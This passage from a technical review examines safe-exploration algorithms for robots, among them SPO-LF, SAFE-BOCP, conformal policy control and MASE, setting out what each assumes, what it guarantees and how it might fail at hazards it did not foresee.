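*Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) proves the interval for independent readings. SPO-LF uses earlier readings to choose each cell, so its readings are not independent. For dependent readings, Li and colleagues use a different multiplier, which grows with the number of features and the length of the run. With five features, 400 steps and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is about 4σR, compared with 6σR in SPO-LF, so closing this gap in the proof would not widen the intervals.

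The theorem also assumes that a cell's features never change, and SPO-LF intersects its confidence intervals as SafeOpt does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into a cell already certified as safe, even though pedestrians were part of the motivation for the method.

### Random grids and a simulated lidar

In the first experiment, Wachi and colleagues gave each cell of a 25 by 25 grid five random features and computed its safety and reward from those features using random weights. One cell's safety therefore gave little or no information about its neighbour's. The robot observed the features of a 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it and started with 10 safety readings. The link function was the identity, and the safety threshold was 0.1. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 400 steps.

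| Method | Unsafe actions | Reported as near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| SPO-LF | 0.0 | yes |
| GLM, safe region first and reward second | 0.0 | yes |
| GP over features | 0.0 | yes |
| GP over position | 0.0 | no |
| GLM that ignores safety | 3.4 | yes |
| Random moves | 49.0 | no |

The GP over position was as safe as SPO-LF, but Wachi and colleagues do not list it among the methods that reached a near-optimal policy. It probably explored very little, because its readings gave it little information about the next cell. In this test, that weakness reduced its reward without causing accidents. A valid L or a short lengthscale had the same effect on the row of cells. The test doesn't show what a GP with a long lengthscale would have done on such a map.

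A GP that took the features as its input did as well as the GLM on both measures, so the main advantage came from the features, not the type of model. SPO-LF still learned faster, because it explores safety and reward together. It also needs less computation, since W has one row per feature regardless of the number of readings. The GP methods didn't finish in a reasonable time on a 150 by 150 grid. SPO-LF learned even faster with a wider field of view, up to 13 by 13 cells.

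Without an extra rule, SPO-LF often got stuck because, when the most promising next cell wasn't certified, the second-best choice was often to stay put and wait for it to be certified. Whenever this happens, Wachi and colleagues send the robot to the certified cells with the least familiar features, until it reaches the most uncertain one.

The grid was an easy case for the model because the safety values came from a GLM with exactly the features that the robot observed. The second experiment used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed hazards. The three features were the lidar observation of the goal, the lidar observation of the nearest hazard and a constant. Because safety changes steeply at a hazard, Wachi and colleagues used the logistic link, with a threshold of 0.7. The robot started with 40 readings from a practice layout with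 one goal and one hazard.

SPO-LF took no unsafe action in 200 runs, each with a different layout. Three deep reinforcement learning methods (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) earned similar rewards but made mistakes while learning. The comparison gives SPO-LF an advantage, because the other three methods limit the total cost over a run rather than the danger of each step. The lidar feature also gives a gradual warning, as the distance to the edge does in the row of cells.

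To use SPO-LF here, Wachi and colleagues had to divide the continuous space into a 50 by 50 grid and reduce the robot's actions to five. They call the method "still far from practical" for real applications with continuous states and actions. They also do not prove that the robot eventually finds the whole safe region.

### What a steep link function costs

SPO-LF doesn't assume that the map is smooth, but it does assume that the link function's slope stays above a positive minimum. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at a score of 0 and is nearly flat at high and low scores. If scores stay between −x and x, the ratio R is cosh²(x/2). As the model separates safe cells from unsafe ones more sharply, the scores become more extreme and the interval widens.

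The table shows how many readings SPO-LF's formula requires to certify a cell with the highest possible score. It assumes that readings are yes/no (σ = 0.5), the threshold is 0.7, δ = 0.05, and every reading comes from a cell with the same feature vector, which has length 1.

| Highest score | Safety value | Slope ratio R | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 14 | 23,000 |
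| 6 | 0.998 | 101 | 1,070,000 |

The cell with a score of 6 is much safer than the one with a score of 2, yet it needs over 600 times as many readings. A model that can represent a sharp edge has a wide interval, so the robot may freeze, as it did with a large L.

Some of this width comes from the proof, because the formula combines the largest slope with the smallest, although the two never occur at the same score. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, point out that in the flat part of the curve the weights are hard to estimate, but errors in them hardly change the prediction. The older bounds include the inverse of the smallest slope as a factor. In the paper's example of online advertising, if one user in a thousand clicks, that factor is about 1,000. Faury and colleagues use the slope near each prediction, which confines the factor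 to a second term that matters less as readings accumulate.

They wanted to limit lost clicks. A similar interval for safety would probably sharply reduce the numbers in the table. But the second term matters most when there are few readings, which is when a robot on unknown ground most needs a reliable interval.

The safety theorem also sets a minimum for the variety of the readings. The smallest eigenvalue of W must be at least

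512 σ²M² (d² + ln(1/δ)) / ξ⁴,

where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the link function and ξ is its smallest slope. In the grid test the link was a straight line, so M was 0 and any invertible W was enough. With a logistic link the fourth power makes the condition severe. Raising the highest score from 2 to 6 multiplies the minimum by about 3.3 million.

The condition can be checked roughly for the Safety-Gym test. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a score of 0.85, so some cells must score at least that much. The definition of ξ also covers weights up to a distance of 1 from the true ones, so it includes scores up to at least 1.85, where the slope is 0.118. With three features, yes/no readings and δ = 0.05, the robot would need more than 220,000 readings before the theorem applied, but it started with 40. Unless those readings were almost free of noise, the theorem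 can't explain why the robot had no accidents.

Maximum likelihood has another problem with yes/no readings. If every reading is "safe", the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on the constant feature grows, so no finite estimate exists. The same happens if some weighted sum of the features perfectly separates the safe readings from the unsafe ones. A robot that explores safely collects mostly "safe" readings, so the choice of starting data is very important.

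SPO-LF can do without smoothness over positions partly because it assumes the robot knows where each action leads. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) drops that assumption. Its robot must stay safe until the end of a run, even though its moves are partly random and initially unknown. To predict the safety of places the robot might end up in, the paper assumes that the features have a Lipschitz constant over states and actions. It also assumes a known cautious policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, which limits how far the state can move in one step. If an obstacle makes the features jump between neighbouring cells, no modest Lipschitz constant is valid, so abrupt changes are a problem again.

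### Hazards that the features leave out

Under the GLM, two cells with the same features have the same safety value. Suppose a camera gives wet asphalt and clear ice identical features, and the robot has measured a thousand cells of wet asphalt without slipping. The robot then certifies the ice as safe, and further readings on wet asphalt only narrow the interval. A road-temperature sensor could distinguish the two.

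Even informative features can fail if they take the wrong form. Steep slopes may endanger a rover both uphill and downhill. If its features are the signed slope and a constant, the score rises or falls steadily with slope, so the model can't rate both extremes as unsafe and level ground as safe. Adding the squared slope as a feature solves this, but the designer has to think of it. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on a method called MASE, that suitable features are often hard to find in complicated environments.

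Lidar has difficulty detecting glass. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) tests path planners with simulated lidar that misses glass 18.8 per cent of the time. If a pane is invisible to the lidar from a particular angle, more scans from that angle won't reveal it, just as they wouldn't reveal the person behind the van.

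Ordinary cameras can miss dangerous heat. In a simulation from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a vehicle on a hot plate looked burnt only after it had left the plate. A safety controller trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the plate, where the damage stayed invisible. When the training included infrared images, the controller accelerated off the plate before the vehicle overheated.

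The viewing angle can hide a drop. If a sensor is mounted 1 metre above the ground and a ditch 1 metre wide lies 10 metres ahead, the sensor can see only the top 10 centimetres of the ditch's far wall. A ditch 20 centimetres deep looks the same as one 5 metres deep until the robot is within 5 metres of it.

*ProTrav* (2026) handles such gaps by fitting a GP to the measured heights and drawing many possible surfaces from it. It computes the traversal cost of each surface, so the planner can account for uncertainty about the heights. In its tests, robots were safer near drops than when they used a map that ignored this uncertainty. But sparse measurements may miss small pits, and the GP then predicts smooth ground there.

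Some dangerous ground looks safe. NASA's Spirit rover became trapped on Mars in ground with weak layers hidden beneath the surface. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (Jiang, Qian and Liu, 2026) cites this case as a reason to measure the ground through a robot's legs. Its method, PSANE, estimates at each footstep how much the robot will slip. It fits a GP over position to these estimates and certifies nearby points with a Lipschitz rule. PSANE again relies on a smoothness assumption because the robot can't sense soft ground ahead of it.

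Jiang and colleagues tested PSANE only in simulation, on lunar-type soil, with a slip limit of 0.5. PSANE reached its goal without violating the limit in all three trials in each of two environments, even though one environment had abrupt changes in firmness. A robot that walked straight towards the goal got stuck every time. With three trials per environment, the true success rate in each could be as low as 37 per cent.

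Jiang and colleagues set L to 2 per metre using the true slip gradients of the simulated terrain, which a robot on the Moon would not have. With their 10-centimetre grid cells, this L allows slip to rise by at most 0.2 from one cell to the next. If slip rose from 0 to 1 within one cell, L would have to be 10 per metre, and the robot would freeze, as in the example with the row of cells. They accept that abrupt changes between terrain types may need more conservative bounds or a separate method to tell the types apart.

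### Recent guarantees for learned perception

Camera images contain far more information than SPO-LF's three features, and neural networks can learn features from them. Some recent methods offer a guarantee tied to the network's error rate, without assuming that safety is smooth. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, in which a model trained on images and text identifies unsafe areas in the robot's current surroundings. The guarantee depends on the model's measured detection rate and on how many observations the robot makes while it travels 4 metres. If the model is slow or the robot is fast, there are fewer chances to detect a hazard.

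In its experiments, CORE guaranteed that at least 90 per cent of trajectories would be safe, and about 93 per cent were. The guarantee holds only if the measured detection rate doesn't overstate how well the robot detects hazards where it operates. If the model doesn't recognise a kind of hazard, driving more slowly gives it more chances to make the same mistake.

A safety guarantee for each step can also be much weaker over a whole walk. *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) combines a GP model of terrain height with conformal prediction, which sets the error margin from the model's errors on other data. On its larger terrains, the guarantee for a walking robot was 85 per cent per step. If failures are independent, that gives only a 4 per cent chance of 20 safe steps in a row. On terrains of 6 by 6 metres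 with height differences of up to 20 centimetres, the model was accurate enough to guarantee 99.5 per cent per step, or about 90 per cent over 20 steps.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a robot's commands using only an ordinary colour camera. After training entirely in simulation, the filter was tested on a real wheeled robot with five people as moving obstacles, none of whom had appeared in the training data. Across 180 episodes, the robot collided less often and kept farther from obstacles with the filter than without it. However, each combination of controller, filter setting and location had only 10 episodes, and even 10 without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

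When learned features omit the hazard, the effect depends on how the designer sets the filter's threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies a ball that must avoid walls and a block that appears only in the camera image. It compares features from a planning model, features trained for safety, and features trained jointly for both. The safety features preserved the block's position much better than the planning model's features did.

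All three filters were calibrated to accept the same small share of dangerous actions, and all came close to it. With the planning features or the joint features, almost every safe action was indistinguishable from some dangerous one, so the filter refused many safe actions. The filter with the safety features refused about half as many. As with the GP over position in the grid test, the missing information reduced performance but did not cause more accidents.

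That result depends on calibration data that include the hazard. The guarantee limits the share of all dangerous actions that the filter accepts, not the share for each kind of hazard. If the filter is allowed to accept 5 per cent of dangerous actions and one kind of hazard accounts for 3 per cent of them, the filter can miss that kind every time and still meet its target.

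## Guarantees that do not assume smoothness

A filter that may accept 5 per cent of dangerous actions needs no Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee is weaker than that of SafeOpt, which aims for no unsafe trials. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) make the same trade-off for tuning by trial and error in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a fraction α chosen by the designer, whatever the shape of the safety function. MASE (Wachi and colleagues, 2023) still aims for no violations but gives the robot an emergency stop for when it can't certify any action.

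### How SAFE-BOCP adjusts its intervals

SafeOpt calculates its multiplier from the norm bound B and the noise. SAFE-BOCP instead uses *online conformal prediction*, which widens a model's intervals after errors and narrows them after successes. It keeps a running score, Δα, and updates it after each trial:

Δαₜ₊₁ = Δαₜ + η(errₜ − α′).

Here errₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The working target α′ is slightly stricter than α. For a run of T trials it is

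α′ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δα₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The new multiplier is set so that a share of a normal distribution equal to the score Δα lies within that many standard deviations of the mean. It is 0 for a score of 0 or less, 0.67 for 0.5 and 1.96 for 0.95. For a score of 1 or more it is infinite, so the algorithm certifies only the safe seed and the next trial is safe.

Suppose T = 100, α = 0.05, η = 2 and the score starts at 0. Then α′ is 0.035, each violation raises the score by 1.93, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.07. If the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm must stay in its seed for the next 14 trials.

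The proof relies on violations happening only while the score is below 1. The score is therefore below 1 just before the last violation, so fewer than (1 − Δα₁)/η + α′(T − 1) violations came before it. Including the last one, the total is at most αT.

This argument uses no property of the safety function, so it covers cliffs and yes/no scores. The function can also change suddenly over time, as long as the seed stays safe and the robot notices every violation.

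The guarantee requires α to be above zero. Without any assumption about the function, readings at some settings prove nothing about the others, so the only way to rule out every violation is to stay in the seed. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every α above zero, but the proof also needs α′ to be positive, which in the example requires α to exceed 0.015. With α = 0.005, no violations are allowed in a run of 100 trials, yet the first trial already uses a finite multiplier and could be unsafe.

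If readings are noisy, the algorithm can't be sure whether a trial was unsafe, so it counts every reading below a small positive margin as a violation. For 100 trials and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a margin of 0.31 keeps the true share of violations within α with 90 per cent probability.

### Five falls in a hundred trials

SAFE-BOCP assumes that any setting can follow any other, so here the row of cells represents controller settings, and every setting from 6 on causes a fall. With a lengthscale of 3 and readings of +1 at settings 4 and 5, the algorithm excludes setting 6 only if the multiplier is above 6.2, which would require a score within a billionth of 1. In practice, it therefore certifies setting 6 as safe whenever it is allowed to leave the seed.

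Each safe reading also lowers the score, which loosens the test for certifying a setting as safe. Once the score reaches 0, the algorithm certifies every setting whose predicted value is above the threshold, however uncertain the prediction is.

The first fall does show where the edge is. After a reading of −1 at setting 6, the model predicts −4.1 for setting 7 and negative values for all the settings beyond. A single edge may therefore cause only one fall. Several separate edges can cause more, up to the five falls that α = 0.05 permits in 100 trials. After 70 safe trials, the score is low enough for four of these falls to happen in a row before the algorithm has to return to its seed.

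A factory that tests 100 recipes can accept five bad batches. The same rate may suit a robot like Solo, which survived 10 failed jumps in 50 trials. But a limit on the share of falls over the whole run doesn't help a robot that breaks in its first fall, because it never completes the 100 trials. The score also counts a slight breach of the threshold and a five-metre drop equally. Finally, the robot must be able to return to its seed after every violation, which a rover at the foot of a cliff usually can't do.

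### Tests against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues first used an artificial safety function made of kernel bumps, with exact safety readings, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They gave both SAFE-BOCP and SafeOpt a lengthscale of 2.7 when the true one was 0.9. With α = 0.3 and 50 trials, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit throughout and had reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible performance by trial 20. At trial 25, SafeOpt had reached 94.5 per cent, and its share of unsafe trials was still above 30 per cent.

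With the correct lengthscale and a valid norm bound B, SafeOpt had no safety violations in runs of 20 trials and reached about 83 per cent of the best performance. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 per cent with α = 0.1, which allows two violations per run. If a fall would destroy the robot, that small gain is not worth the risk, so SafeOpt is the better choice for a designer who really knows B.

Film ratings were a harder test, because a viewer may give very different ratings to two films that are similar under the model. The algorithms recommended 100 films to each of 10 users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within every limit tested. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, SAFE-BOCP again met its target. SafeOpt met its own target only when the noise was large, because more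 noise widens its intervals.

### Later conformal methods

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to cases where safe means not much worse than an established alternative. In a drug trial, for example, nobody observes how a patient on the new drug would have done on the standard one. The method estimates a cautious bound on that outcome from earlier data and lowers the permitted violation rate, α, to allow for errors in the estimate. If α starts at 0.05 and each estimate has a 1 per cent error rate, the permitted rate falls to about 4 per cent with one estimate and about 1 per cent with four.

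If the mix of patients changes suddenly, the method pauses and reweights the earlier data, but its theorem assumes that it detects the change immediately. The theorem also limits the probability of a violation in each trial, although the result it builds on limits only the share of violations over a whole run. The tests used a reaction simulator and film ratings. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

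*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe enough and a new one trained for performance. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method caps how much more likely the new policy may make an action than the safe policy does, then rescales the probabilities. To choose the cap, it estimates the new policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's past results.

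The proof requires smoothness only in how the robot's policy changes with the cap, and the formula for the cap ensures this. Nobody has to know how steep the terrain is. But the safe policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take, and the distribution of situations must stay the same.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot that falls at every cliff can still meet its limit if cliffs are rare. A calibrated filter can likewise miss a rare kind of hazard every time. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on predicting robot-arm movements in an existing data set, with artificial safety limits, and on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80 per cent of the sequences proposed in the design test were invalid. An invalid sequence wastes one evaluation, a much smaller loss than a broken robot.

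Although some recent work drops the norm bound, *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still assumes one for every safety constraint, along with a safe starting point.

### MASE and the emergency stop

MASE is for reinforcement-learning robots that don't know in advance where their actions lead. Each action in each state has a safety cost g between 0 and 1, which must stay at or below a threshold b. The model supplies a predicted cost μ and an *uncertainty quantifier* Γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost must lie within Γ of μ for every action in every state. The robot may take an action only if μ + Γ is at most b.

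If the robot reaches a state where no action passes this test, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and puts it back at its starting state. The algorithm then replaces the reward for the action that led there with a penalty,

−c / (smallest Γ of any action in the new state),

where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if the smallest Γ is 0.5 and −20 if it is 0.05. Early in training Γ is wide and many stops are unnecessary, so the penalties are mild. As Γ shrinks, the algorithm recalculates the penalties in its stored experience, and the robot learns to avoid states that leave it without a certified action.

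Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MASE never violates a safety limit. Every permitted action is safe if Γ is valid, and they assume the stop is always safe. They also show that the penalties don't change which policy is best if c is large enough, the best policy keeps a margin from the threshold, and Γ is at most half that margin everywhere.

### A stop that the model never triggers

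On the row of cells, suppose a step onto the floor has a cost of 0, a step into cell 6 has a cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. A GP with the same lengthscale, readings and multiplier of 2 as before predicts a cost of 0.05 for cell 6, with a Γ of 0.14. The step easily passes the safety check, and the robot falls without making an emergency stop. The stop protects the robot when the model's uncertainty is high, but that uncertainty is low at an unforeseen cliff.

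A valid Γ would prevent the fall, but Wachi and colleagues call it "highly challenging" to find one that works in general. Their GP version again assumes a bounded RKHS norm, so the accident-or-freeze dilemma returns. Another version uses a generalized linear model, as SPO-LF does, and needs features that reveal the edge. At least in the GP version, MASE therefore moves the smoothness assumption into Γ without removing it.

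### When stopping doesn't work

MASE does not require that the robot be able to return to states known to be safe. It checks only the next action and relies on an emergency stop if it can't verify any action as safe. The theorem assumes that the stop works from every state, whereas GoSafe and GoSafeOpt use a backup controller only where earlier trials support it.

This assumption can fail on a slope. Suppose a rover drives at 1 metre per second and its wheels have a friction coefficient of 0.5. With the wheels locked, it stops within 10 centimetres on level ground and within 40 centimetres going down a 20° slope. Above about 27° it keeps sliding. If the rover drives down such a slope and no further action is certified, the algorithm commands a stop that the rover can't make. The designer could forbid slopes that are too steep for the brakes, but the model would then have to predict the slope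 before the rover gets there.

Traffic has the same problem. MASE allows the threshold b to change at every step and receives its value only at that step, so a designer could lower it whenever a person comes into view. But the vehicle in the pedestrian example needs 1.5 metres to stop, so if somebody steps out 1 metre ahead, it may hit them even if the algorithm orders a stop immediately.

In the simulations, the stop restarted the episode. Outside a simulator, somebody may have to fetch the robot, which is impossible for a rover on Mars. Wachi and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest that future robots learn to return to the start by themselves.

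### What the MASE experiments tested

The main tests used two Safety-Gym tasks, in which a simulated point robot and car had to reach a goal among hazards. MASE stayed within the safety limit in every episode of all five training runs. Three standard learning methods repeatedly exceeded the limit, and Sauté RL, a method designed for strict limits, exceeded it in some episodes. After training, MASE earned less reward than the others.

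However, each step in a hazard cost 1, and the limit was a total cost of 20 per episode, with later steps discounted, so a robot could spend 20 steps in hazards without a violation. Because no step costs more than 1, every action passes MASE's test until the remaining allowance falls below 1. The experiment shows that MASE can stop before it exhausts an allowance, but provides little evidence about whether its GP can predict the edge of a hazard.

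MASE also needed its emergency stop often. The car stopped this way in 397 of 500 episodes, and still did so in 46 of the last 100. The point robot did so in 154 of 500 episodes and 24 of the last 100. The timing of the stops clearly mattered, because most episodes exceeded the limit under a similar method that stops only after a violation.

In a second test, on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, MASE had no violations and earned 2.4 times the reward of Wachi and Sui's 2020 method, which violated safety on 87 grids. The safety threshold changed over time, which the older method can't handle. But MASE received the new threshold at every step, and the safety costs themselves did not change, so the test doesn't show how MASE would respond to a sudden unseen danger. With a fixed threshold, both methods had no violations and earned the same reward.

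### What each method asks of the designer

| Method | What must be right | Promise | At an unforeseen cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, SafeMDP | L and B | No violations, with high probability | Freezes if L and B are valid, may fall if not |
| LoSBO | L and the noise limit | No violations | Freezes if L is valid, may fall if not |
| SAFE-BOCP | A seed that stays safe and within reach; detection of every violation | At most a share α of trials unsafe | May fall, then becomes more cautious |
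| Conformal policy control | A safe policy; a stable mix of situations | Average loss close to α or below | May fall if such cliffs are rare |
| MASE with a GP | B; a stop that works everywhere | No violations, with high probability | Freezes or stops if B is valid, may fall if not |

Unlike L and B, the fraction α is the designer's choice and depends only on how many violations are acceptable. For SAFE-BOCP, the engineer can also check the other requirements before the run, for instance by dropping a spare robot from the expected height to see whether it still drives back.

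An engineer can likewise test MASE's assumption about the brakes by trying them on a ramp of known steepness, but has no such test for its other assumption, which concerns Γ.
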